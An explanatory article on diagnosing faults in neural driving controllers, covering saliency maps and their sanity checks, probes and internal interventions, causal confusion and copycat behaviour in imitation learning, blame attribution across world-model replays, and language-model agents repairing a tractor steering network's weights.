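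In another picture, the map marked the grass at the edge of the road. Bojarski and colleagues counted this as a success, since a human driver would use the same cue. Yet Pomerleau's vehicle went off course at the bridge because its network relied on grass that was missing there. The map can show that a network responds to grass, but an engineer still has to find out what the network does without it.

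The maps were more useful for debugging when the engineers compared them with steering errors. For the 2016 paper, they trained two networks on 190,000 images from a public set of road recordings. In one pair of nearly identical consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared, the bright area on the map moved to the right marking, and the steering error went from −2.65 to +3.21 degrees of steering-wheel angle. On a sharp turn where the error was about 21 degrees, the map highlighted poor cues. Bojarski and colleagues chose these examples by hand and didn't report how often a poor map coincided with a large error.

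### What the map leaves out

After the convolutional layers, PilotNet has several fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. VisualBackProp does not account for these layers. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), which uses VisualBackProp, acknowledges that the method's maps may therefore not show what determines the output.

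The 2020 version of PilotNet calculates seven possible paths, including staying in the lane and taking an exit. According to Bojarski and colleagues, all seven use the same convolutional layers and differ only in the final fully connected ones, while the saliency map uses only the earlier layers. The map is therefore the same whichever path the car takes. A fault in the final layers could make the network confuse the exit with the lane without changing the map.

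The mathematics has a related gap. In *VisualBackProp*, Bojarski and colleagues define a pixel's true contribution by following every path from that pixel to the last convolutional layer:

x × Σ Π [w × a/(a + b)].

Here x is the pixel's value, w is the weight of a connection along the path, and a and b are the activity and bias of the unit it leads to. The product runs along a path, and the sum covers all paths. Their map calculates

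c × x × Σ Π a,

where c is a constant. They argue that the two are close when the filters are small. But a weight can be negative, while an activity in these layers can't be. The true contribution can therefore distinguish a pixel that raises activity from one that lowers it, and the map cannot.

The engineers also tested their maps by shifting parts of the image. PilotNet's steering changed far more when they shifted the marked regions than when they shifted everything else. This is good evidence that the marked regions mattered in general, but it doesn't show how each object affected the steering.

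### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

Lane lines, kerbs and the bottoms of cars are all strong edges, so an edge detector would mark them too, without any information about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some saliency maps closely resembled an edge detector's output, and proposed two tests.

In the first test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output, and redrew the saliency map after each layer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change. Maps made from the plain gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the output, did change. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets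 negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random.

The second test used a network trained on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The labels no longer depended on which digit an image showed. Given a picture of a 0, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as though its shape had determined the network's answer.

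Some methods passed or failed depending on how the researchers compared the maps. With gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values had changed, and a correlation that took signs into account fell to about zero almost at once. An engineer who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

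VisualBackProp cannot fully pass the first test, because randomizing the weights in the fully connected layers does not change its map. There is some evidence that the map depends on the convolutional layers. Bojarski and colleagues drew maps of one road image at six points in training, from a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data to the end of the 32nd. The lane markings emerged gradually, which an edge-outlining program could not have reproduced. The unmarked crosswalk line is also evidence against simple edge detection.

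They also pointed out that their maps were very similar to those from layer-wise relevance propagation. This similarity is less reassuring than it seemed at the time, because *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of a network were randomized. The paper proposes modified methods that respond much more to such changes.

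*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions these tests and argues that their results depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, because there is little else to respond to. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. With these pictures, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the correct object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This evidence gave no reason to prefer either method.

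The original result still holds for the kind of pictures Adebayo and colleagues used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to a newer type of image network. For a driving network, the two-object version seems more relevant, since a road scene contains many things that could explain the steering.

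### From a bright patch to an explanation

Even a saliency map that depends on the network needs interpretation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps to explain networks trained by reinforcement learning to play video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, all based on reading bright areas as what the network was focusing on. Forty of the claims also explained the network's behaviour, but only three were backed by any further experiment.

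Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games whose state they could change. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. The map was bright around the gap, which fitted a popular belief that these networks learn to aim at it. If the network had learned this, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers mirrored the bricks or moved them sideways. Instead, the brightness around the gap depended heavily on where the gap was, so the network had not learned to aim at gaps in general.

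The second game, Amidar, displays the player's score on the screen, and the map was often as bright over the score as over the player. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, such as holding it fixed or resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change made the network play worse, by different amounts, but the brightness over the score followed nearly the same course as before. The network did depend on the score, as the map suggested, but an engineer watching the map would have seen almost no sign of trouble.

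Measurements over 1,000 frames gave little support to the impression that the maps of Amidar were also brighter over enemies close to the player, as they might be if the network were tracking threats. The correlations between distance and brightness were weak and inconsistent, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

These results cover one type of network on two simple games, so they don't show how often such explanations are wrong. The map was arguably helpful in the Breakout case, because redrawing it on altered scenes refuted the explanation. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are good for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. The same limit applies to the parked cars in PilotNet's map. The network may have used them as the edge of the road, as the engineers supposed, or as obstacles to avoid, and the map is consistent with both.

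### Reading predictions from a driver's internal activity

A saliency map marks places in an image, but an engineer may also want to know whether a driving network has detected that the car on the left is about to pull in. To investigate this, researchers train a probe, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from the network's internal activity.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three controllers. One learned by behaviour cloning from up to 80,000 recorded traffic scenes, and another by reinforcement learning in up to 10,000. The third, SMART, is a more advanced imitation model that predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. All three receive the positions and movements of vehicles as numbers, so the study examines how a network uses this information and not how it might extract it from camera images.

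The researchers divided the 100-metre by 100-metre area around the car into 64 square cells. Each probe predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. The probes were linear, meaning that they scored each cell by a weighted sum of the network's internal activities, with a fixed set of weights for each cell, and chose the cell with the highest score. A probe this simple can't do much calculation, so if it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the calculation needed for the prediction.

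Some of the answer is already in the input, because a car's current position and speed help predict where it will be in a second. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes directly on the input and subtracted their scores from those of the first set. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged F1 over the cells, so rare cells count as much as common ones.

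For the behaviour-cloning network, probes of the car's own future position scored above 50 per cent. Probes of other vehicles' positions scored below 10 per cent. The table gives the improvement over raw input, in percentage points, for probes of other vehicles:

| Controller and training scenes | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
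| Behaviour cloning, 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, 80,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | −0.8 |

Training the behaviour-cloning network on more than 10,000 scenes did not improve its predictions of other vehicles. Its rate of collisions with them was 7.3 per cent with both 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, and 6.0 per cent with 20,000. The reinforcement-learning network drove better with more training, and its collision rate fell from 9.1 to 2.3 per cent, but its internal activity became less useful for predicting other vehicles four seconds ahead, until it was slightly worse than the raw input. Good driving evidently didn't require long-range predictions that a linear probe could find. Jeon and colleagues suggest that this network concentrated on the near future, partly because it received only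 the current moment as input, while the behaviour-cloning network received five successive moments.

More data helped the behaviour-cloning network disregard distant vehicles. With 10,000 scenes or more, the probe's advantage over raw input was greater for vehicles that would be close to the car a second later. But among nearby vehicles, the network's internal activity did not distinguish those getting closer from those moving away.

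### Empty roads and late warnings

Jeon and colleagues then removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes not used in training. When the controller's car was the only one left, it went off the road more often and made less progress towards its goal, even though an emptier road should be easier to drive on. The effect was smaller in networks trained on more data.

They concluded that the networks relied spuriously on other vehicles. This is plausible because a line of traffic is a good guide to where the road goes, as the grass was for ALVINN. But the networks could also have struggled on the empty road just because it was unfamiliar, since the training data contained very few scenes with a single car. In the scenes where performance fell most, the probes' predictions of the car's own future position became confused after it left the road, which is consistent with either explanation.

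The most worrying result is that the networks showed little sign of anticipating collisions. For each collision in the simulator, the researchers took the probe's predictions of other vehicles at one to four seconds before impact and compared them with the average over whole drives. If a network anticipated the danger, the predicted probability should rise early in the cells around the other vehicle. In the behaviour-cloning network, the signal stayed weak and scattered until the final second, when it became concentrated close to the car. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, though it crashed too rarely to provide data for much of the grid.

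Jeon and colleagues judged that a prediction one second ahead comes too late to avoid a crash, but for a stationary obstacle this depends on the car's speed. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at a town speed of 50 kilometres per hour stops in about 12 metres. It would otherwise cover 14 metres in a second, so one second is barely enough. At a highway speed of 100 kilometres per hour, the car needs 48 metres to stop and has only 28, so the prediction comes far too late.

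The researchers compared the collisions only with ordinary driving. They didn't also examine close calls in which the network avoided a collision. If the signal came just as late in those, lateness would not explain the crashes.

The grid may also account for part of the delay. Each cell is 12.5 metres wide, more than three highway lanes. A car in the next lane can drift all the way into the controller's lane without changing cells, so the probe's correct answer stays the same. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the cells are coarse and suggest probes that predict an exact position.

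A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing from the network either. Suppose a network signals that a neighbouring car is about to pull in by activating exactly one of two hidden units. Later layers can detect that combination, but a linear probe can't, because no weighted sum of the two activities is high when only one unit is active and low when both or neither are. The low scores for other vehicles may therefore understate how much information the networks contained about them.

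A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but that information may have no effect on its steering. Engineers also have to choose a quantity and label thousands of examples of it before they can train a probe, so they would not have built one for the size of a patch of grass unless they already suspected that the grass affected the steering.

### Changing a prediction inside the network

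To find out whether predictions of other vehicles affected the car's plan, Jeon and colleagues changed them inside the network. They adapted a method that Thomas Bush and colleagues had used in 2025 to study planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning. In Jeon's networks, 128 numbers represent each vehicle at an early layer. A probe's weights for one cell also form a list of 128 numbers, and adding a multiple of that list to the vehicle's own numbers shifts the network's internal prediction towards that cell:

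g′ = g + α × w.

Here g is the original activity, w is the probe's weights for the chosen cell, averaged over the future times, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe at a later layer read the car's planned path.

In some scenes, the researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the plan improved.

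| Controller | Plan adapted to a new prediction | Plan improved after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

The plan responded as intended in 113 of 181 cases, or 62 per cent. This is better evidence than a probe alone can give, because it links the internal prediction to something later in the network. The behaviour-cloning network's plan changed route successfully in 20 of 23 cases, but it sped the car up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have. An engineer could investigate this weakness with further tests.

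The corrections matter most for debugging, but the numbers are small. In one failed case, the researchers corrected the prediction for another vehicle and the car's plan turned in the wrong direction. They also tried random positions in a few scenes, which often left the plan unchanged or made it erratic. However, they give no success rate for random changes to compare with the 62 per cent.

Engineers can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. They can then look for features that correspond to something recognisable, without having to choose every quantity in advance. Jeon and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Omer Sahin Tas and Royden Wagner combined this technique with probes to interpret a motion-prediction network and control the movement it predicted for the car.

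In Jeon's experiments, altering the network counted as a success if it changed the path that the second probe read from it. The experiments did not include driving with the altered networks, so it remains unknown whether correcting a prediction would have prevented any of the collisions.

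## How can a suspected cause be tested?

Jeon and colleagues changed predictions inside a network because a successful probe could not show whether those predictions affected the planned path. Any suspected cause raises the same problem, because a saliency map or a set of test scores can show that something is correlated with a failure but not that it causes the failure. An intervention tests whether the behaviour depends on one thing by deliberately changing it and keeping the rest the same.

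De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the difference between observing a variable and setting it with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings from this car, the probability that the driver is braking when the light is on, P(brake | light on), is close to 1. If someone rewired the light and switched it on at random, the driver would brake no more often than usual. The probability of braking in this second case is P(brake | do(light on)), where "do" marks a value that an experimenter sets. The two probabilities differ because the light doesn't make the driver brake.

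An engineer can test whether a controller uses a feature of the scene, such as its brightness, by editing the camera image and running the network again. Changing what a human driver sees is much harder, but it shows whether the controller should use that feature. ALVINN's steering depended on the brightness of the roadside and the driver's did not, so the grass was a spurious feature.

### Shifting and masking parts of an image

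In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues used an intervention to check PilotNet's saliency maps: they shifted parts of 200 road images. In each image, they selected the pixels with saliency above a threshold and extended the selected area by 30 pixels, because units deep in the network respond to wide patches of the image. They then moved only the selected area sideways, only the background, and finally the whole image.

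Moving the whole image roughly imitates a car that has shifted sideways in its lane, so the network should steer back. Moving only the selected area changed the steering almost as much as moving the whole image, and in proportion to the distance moved. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

The extra 30 pixels on each side make the result less precise. A lane line 5 pixels wide becomes a band 65 pixels wide, so the test can't show whether the network used the line or the road surface beside it. Bojarski and colleagues also reported the median change over the 200 images, which could look good even if the network behaved quite differently on 99 of them.

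In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) tested regions of the view one at a time. Their steering network's attention mechanism divides the view into 200 cells, gives each cell a weight, and multiplies the cell's features by that weight before the network steers. A cell with a high weight can still have no effect on the steering. For example, the network may give weight to bushes where road signs often stand, even when no sign is there.

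Kim and Canny tested which regions of the images affected the network's steering. They scattered 500 random points over the images, with more points where attention was high, and grouped neighbouring points into regions. They then set every pixel in one region to zero, ran the network again, and measured how much worse its steering prediction became. Regions that made no difference were removed from the attention map. These made up 62 per cent of the regions in about seven hours of public recordings from Comma.ai, and 58 per cent in about an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre. Attention was therefore a poor guide to what affected the steering, even though it is part of the network's own calculation.

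Kim and Canny use "spurious" to mean that a removed region had no effect on the output. The grass in ALVINN's images had a large effect, so it would have stayed on the map. The test shows what a network uses, but an engineer still has to judge whether the network should use it.

Masking can also miss a real cause. Suppose a network steers correctly as long as either lane line is visible. Masking one line alone changes nothing because the other is still there, so both look irrelevant. An engineer would have to mask them together to find that they matter. With 10 regions there are 45 pairs to try, and more combinations if three regions can stand in for one another.

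The colour of the mask also matters. Setting pixels to zero makes them black, and grass was already nearly black in ALVINN's images. An engineer who masked the grass this way would have seen almost no change in the steering and might have wrongly concluded that the network did not rely on the grass. Painting the same corner white would have shown that it did. It is safer to try several replacements, preferably ones that could occur on a road.

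### Causal confusion

Suppose a network learns to drive from recordings that include the dashboard. The brake light predicts the driver's braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the network never starts braking. A network of the same design trained with the dashboard hidden has to rely on cues such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well. De Haan and colleagues regard worse driving with more information as the telltale sign of causal confusion.

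They reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but also gave some networks the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. When the networks acted for themselves, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others' scores, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra information had lower error on recorded play but scored lower when it played the game itself.

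De Haan and colleagues also cited an experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving network that received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove 54 per cent as far and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55, so the difference in distance is probably better evidence.

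It would be convenient to find the true causes by analysing the recordings. One standard test asks whether a variable still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where two variables were real causes and the third was the added copy of the previous action. They measured how much each one revealed about the expert's action, in bits:

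| Variable | On its own | Once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action | 0.654 | 0.027 |

According to this test, none of the three is a cause. The test fails because MountainCar has no randomness, so the past already determines the current situation, which therefore adds no information. Much of what a driving controller sees is nearly as predictable from one moment to the next.

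### Finding the cause by trying out the alternatives

De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions to find the causes. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the input as a set of separate variables, such as the pedestrian and the brake light.
2. Train one network while hiding a random selection of the variables each time, and tell the network which ones are hidden. It learns a way of acting for every possible selection.
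3. Let the network act with different selections hidden, and record its total score for each run.
4. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable raises or lowers the score, try the promising selections more often, and keep the best one.

Two variables give four possible selections. The one that shows only the brake light does badly as soon as a pedestrian appears, and the one that shows only the pedestrian does well. Thirty variables give 2³⁰, or about a billion, but the regression needs to estimate only one weight per variable and a constant.

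In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the true causes after tens of runs. An alternative method, which learns by comparing its own behaviour with the expert's, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. For the Atari games, the researchers first compressed each image to 30 or 50 numbers. The method then removed the harm from the extra information in two of the three games and reduced it in the third.

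When the network can't practise, an expert can answer questions instead. The researchers chose situations in which the selections disagreed most and asked the expert what to do. On MountainCar and Hopper, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper. It didn't work on the Atari games, apparently because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of playing well.

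The method depends heavily on its first step, which separates the input into possible causes. When De Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three variables so that each number contained a bit of all three, the score fell from −137 to −145 with practice runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. A camera image also mixes possible causes together, and an engineer has no list of them to start from. The researchers tested the remedy only in simplified settings that they built to show the problem. The practice runs are also a bad idea on a real road, because some of them would use the faulty rule.

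### Copying the previous action

De Haan's team always added the previous action as the extra variable. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, noticed this and argued that many reported cases of causal confusion are examples of the copycat problem, in which a network learns to repeat the driver's previous action. A network that sees several recent images can infer that action, which is usually the same as the current one.

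Suppose a recording of a car at a red light has 50 frames of braking followed by 50 frames of accelerating. A network that repeats the driver's previous action gets only one frame wrong, the one in which the light turns green. When the network drives, it repeats its own previous action, so it keeps braking and never moves. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) shows such a failure in the CARLA driving simulator. Researchers using CARLA had already named it the inertia problem.

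Wen and colleagues looked for copying of earlier actions in six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, first on the expert's behaviour and then on the behaviour of a controller that had learned from the expert. In all six, the learned controller's actions were easier to predict. For a simulated humanoid, the mean squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the learned controller. The robots whose actions had become most predictable also tended to perform worst. Some controllers that had learned from a running robot never started to run.

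This check is easy to run and needs no access to the network's internals, but it still only measures a correlation. A network that smooths out an expert's small random movements will also be more predictable, even if it isn't copying. A more direct test would give the controller a false history. An engineer could show it a green light and a clear road, once after images from a moving car and once after images from a stationary one. A controller that remains stopped only after the stationary images is probably copying.

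To stop the controller from copying its previous action, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover that action from the controller's internal activity, and trained the controller to make this difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would have discarded useful information, because the previous action is usually the same as the correct current one. They therefore also gave the second network the correct current action, so that the controller was trained to remove only the information about the past that it didn't need. This improved performance on a range of tasks without requiring the controller to practise the task or query an expert during training.

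Other remedies hide the misleading information. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes how Bansal and colleagues removed the car's past path from half of the training examples for ChauffeurNet, a Waymo system. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while performing the task to steer the network away from irrelevant parts of the image. It also works when combined with OREO, an earlier method that hides whole objects at random, much as Pomerleau's software repainted them.

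### Is it a problem of causes or of unfamiliar situations?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, think the causal explanation is mostly mistaken and attribute these failures to covariate shift caused by the controller's own actions. In their example, a car brakes by mistake at a yellow light. That action becomes part of the next input, and because the network has learned that braking follows braking, the car keeps braking.

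A confounder, or hidden common cause, can make P(brake | light on) differ from P(brake | do(light on)), and then no amount of recorded data is enough to learn the right rule. Spencer and colleagues argue that de Haan's experiments had no confounder, because the learner could see every variable that influenced the expert. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's rule, plain behaviour cloning would learn that rule. They therefore attribute the failure to insufficient data or a network that can't represent the rule.

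A small calculation shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose a recording has 500 frames in which the driver doesn't brake and a single stop lasting 50 frames, with a pedestrian in the way throughout the stop. The network misjudges whether there is a pedestrian in 5 per cent of frames, at random, so it detects one in about 48 of the 50 braking frames and 25 of the others. If its input doesn't include the brake light, its best rule is to brake whenever it detects a pedestrian, which gives about 28 errors.

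If the network's input includes the light, which shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, the best rule is to copy the light. When the light is off, the network detects a pedestrian in about 26 frames, but the driver starts braking in only one of them, so the best guess is not to brake. When the light is on, the driver keeps braking in 49 frames out of 50. Copying the light makes two errors in 550 frames instead of 28, but on the road the network never brakes. As with ALVINN's grass, a longer recording with the same proportions would give the same rule.

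If the network recognised pedestrians perfectly, enough data would teach it to brake for them whether the light is on or off, as the driver always does. This supports Spencer's view that the problem involves nothing mysterious about causes. But no camera network recognises everything perfectly, so more data of the same kind may not help.

Spencer and colleagues have some evidence for their view. In their tests, plain behaviour cloning came within the expert's normal variation on nearly all of seven standard tasks, including a score of 500 out of 500 on CartPole. They also repeated earlier experiments in which it had done badly, including some of de Haan's, and got reasonable results with stronger training and different networks. They concluded that the tasks were too easy to show the failures that occur on real roads.

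Their own remedy is to run the controller in a simulator, see which situations it gets into, and give more weight to the expert's examples of those situations. This works only if the expert sometimes got into them too. If the expert never drifted towards the kerb, for instance, there are no examples of drifting to reweight. They also had little room to show an improvement, because plain behaviour cloning already did so well on the standard tasks.

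They concede that de Haan's team would be right if a cause were hidden. For instance, a driver may brake because of a siren that the cameras can't record. The brake light is then the best available clue, even with unlimited data.

Under either explanation, an engineer with a faulty controller would first change the suspected feature and see whether the behaviour changes, but the next steps differ. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) treats the problem as a persistent hazard, whatever it is called. It reports that each case has needed its own fix, apart from DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. Newer cases include robots whose actions depend on the camera's viewpoint and not on their instructions.

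### Finding the moment that caused a failure

The tests so far change part of an input, but sometimes the engineer needs to know which moment in a long drive caused the failure. This is often the case when a controller does well in a simulator and badly outside it, because the simulator differs from reality in many places and most of the differences are harmless.

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the harmful errors in a world model. A world model is a simulator, often a learned one, that predicts what the controller will see next and what reward it will get. The method replays one recorded real-world run. At chosen time steps, the world model generates what happens next. At the other steps, the replay follows the recording until the two diverge, after which the world model generates the rest. The method therefore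 needs no further runs in the real world.

If handing a step to the world model restores the lost score, something that really happened at that step caused the loss. When several steps matter, Li and colleagues divide the blame by Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a team's result among its members. Let R(S) be the score when the world model controls the set of steps S. The share of step t is the average of

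R(S with t added) − R(S)

over every order in which the steps could be added. The shares always add up to the whole difference in score.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this on Pong. Their world model was the unmodified game, which a trained controller won with the full 21 points. Their "real world" was the same game with the screen blacked out at 15 moments, where the controller scored 15 points. Comparing the images would flag all 15 blackouts, but the method attributed the lower score to only two of them, at steps 536 and 1311 of about 1,860. The first point was lost at step 600, so an engineer who inspected that moment would have looked 64 steps too late. An appendix to the paper gives the loss in this run as 3 points rather than 6, but it names the same two steps.

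To see how the shares work, suppose the loss is 6 points and removing the blackout at step 1311 wins back 2 of them. Removing the one at step 536 lets the controller hit a ball it had missed, and the game takes a different course. The world model then supplies everything that follows, including step 1311, so all 6 points come back. The two possible orders give

step 536: (6 + 4)/2 = 5

step 1311: (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

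This also shows a bias in the method. If the blackouts really caused losses of 4 points and 2 points, the method attributes some of the later blackout's loss to the earlier one, because the replay can't return to the recorded events once the game has changed. The ranking is right here, but the exact shares are less reliable.

Trying every combination of 1,860 steps would take 2¹⁸⁶⁰ replays, a number with more than 500 digits. Li and colleagues avoid this by halving:

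1. Split the run into two halves and treat each half as a single step.
2. Calculate the share of blame for each half.
3. Drop any block with practically no blame, and split the others in two.
4. Repeat until the blocks are single steps.

In the Pong run, steps 536 and 1311 fall in different halves, so the method keeps both halves and splits them into four blocks of 465 steps. It assigns blame to the blocks from 466 to 930 and from 931 to 1395 and drops the other two. Every later round also has at most four blocks, or 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow the blocks to single steps, because 2¹¹ is 2,048 and the run has 1,860 steps. The first round needs 4 replays and each of the other ten needs at most 16, for a maximum of 164. Li and colleagues report 156. Without the halving, the same method failed to find the two steps even with 5,000 replays.

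Halving can miss a cause when effects cancel. If one blackout loses two points and another in the same block gains two, the block appears to have no effect and the search drops it. Li and colleagues assume that this is rare, because any change usually lowers the score of a controller trained to do well in the world model. The method also takes a lot of computation when many steps matter.

Pong with artificial blackouts is an easy test because the blackouts were the world model's only errors. Li and colleagues therefore also tested two learned world models whose errors nobody knew in advance. This time they did the reverse, replacing steps in the world model's imagined run with real events until it predicted the real outcome. For a learned model of Pong, this took an average of 2.7 replacements when they ranked the steps by blame, compared with 6.0 when they ranked them by the error in the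 predicted image. For a model of a robot handling a cube, it took 5.2 when they ranked by blame, compared with 6.4 when they ranked by the error in the model's internal prediction.

The advantage is less reliable than these averages suggest. Li and colleagues ranked the blame in two ways, by its size alone and by how far it pointed in the direction of the gap, and each average comes from whichever ranking did better on that task. With the rankings swapped, the averages are 5.4 for Pong and 7.0 for the cube, and the cube's is worse than the 6.4 from prediction error. They recommend trying both rankings, which is sensible but lengthens the search.

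### A red light that turned green

Li and colleagues also applied the method to a driving controller, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, with a single front camera. The "real" images came from NuRec, a reconstruction of a recorded drive that can show the scene from wherever the car goes. The world model was OmniDreams, which generates each image from a map, the positions of other road users and the preceding images.

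In a night scene, the car waits at a red light. In NuRec's images, the light is red until 5.5 seconds into the drive and green by 6.7 seconds. In OmniDreams' images, the red fades within a second and the light is green by 2 seconds, so the car drives off. Over ten runs, the car moved an average of 0.09 metres with NuRec's images and 3.28 metres with OmniDreams'. Li and colleagues examined the run with the largest gap, in which the car moved 0.10 metres with NuRec's images and 5.85 metres with OmniDreams'.

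They divided the drive into nine blocks of 0.8 seconds, few enough to try all 2⁹ = 512 combinations. They attributed the most blame to the block from 1.05 to 1.85 seconds. When they used NuRec's images in that block alone, the light later turned amber instead of green and the car stayed where it was.

Ranking the blocks by prediction error would have led an engineer to the wrong one first. Li and colleagues measured this error by having OmniDreams predict each image from the real images just before it. The block responsible had the third-lowest error of the nine, averaging 3.7 on a scale of 255. OmniDreams keeps the light red when it starts from real images and turns it green only when it builds on images it has generated itself. The block with the largest error began three seconds after the light had turned green in the generated images. The car still moved 4.79 metres when that block was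 replaced, and following the ranking would have taken six replacements to stop it.

The case is useful partly because it shows that the fault was not in the controller. Alpamayo drove off at what looked like a green light, so retraining it to wait would have been the wrong repair. However, the researchers chose this single run by hand, and NuRec is itself a reconstruction, so the comparison is between two simulators.

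### Repair as a test of a diagnosis

A repair is also an intervention that tests a diagnosis, because correcting the supposed cause should remove the failure if the diagnosis is right. In his work on the bridge, Pomerleau compared two repairs. General random noise didn't help, but noise aimed at the roadside did, which supports his explanation better than a single successful repair would have.

A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a working repair. Oksanen (2026) found this in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, a study of a steering network with 253 weights. The network had learned to steer a simulated tractor whose steering responded quickly. Oksanen moved it to a simulation of a real research tractor, whose wheels take 0.45 seconds to start responding to a command and then approach the commanded angle gradually. The network strayed more than two metres from 352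 of 512 test paths, each 60 metres long.

Oksanen gave ten separate agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the network's weights, the tractor's equations and a record of a bad drive. Each had to write new weights directly, without running a simulation. All ten concluded that the wheels lagged behind the commands, so the network kept commanding more steering than it needed and the tractor swung from side to side.

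Only two of the ten repairs worked, meaning the tractor completed every path with a smaller error than before. Five others improved on the original network, and three made it worse. Among the eight unsuccessful repairs, the number of failed paths ranged from 21 to 501.

The agents' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were copies of one model and could easily have shared a mistake. They also had the same instructions, which described the tractor's delay and the network's history. We know their diagnosis was right because Oksanen had slowed the steering on purpose, but they misjudged how much to change.

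A quantity called the damping ratio explains most of the difference between the repairs. The original network had a ratio of 0, at which a swing never dies away. At 0.26, the lowest value among the study's final controllers, each swing is about 18 per cent as large as the one before. Repairs with higher ratios failed fewer paths, with a rank correlation of −0.98. Scaling every steering response by the same factor could not raise the ratio above 0.32, and the best such change still failed 170 paths. A good repair had to change the balance between the network's responses, which is hard to get right without a test.

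Oksanen then let two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, test their repairs in up to 25 attempts each. After each valid attempt, the model received the results on 64 practice paths and a record of the drive around the worst error. On the 512 test paths, failures fell from 352 to 0 for GPT-6 Astra and to 1 for Claude Fable 5.1. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, needed only one round of feedback. Its first repair left some failures, but its second completed every path.

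Feedback probably made most of the difference, but the instructions for the longer sessions also suggested using control theory. Oksanen ran only one session for each model and was still developing those instructions at the time.

A successful repair can be weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it, because testing can repair a network without any diagnosis. Oksanen also used a simple program that made random changes to the weights and kept those that helped. In five trials of 25 attempts each, it reduced the number of failed paths to between 1 and 28, though its steering was usually less accurate than the language models'.

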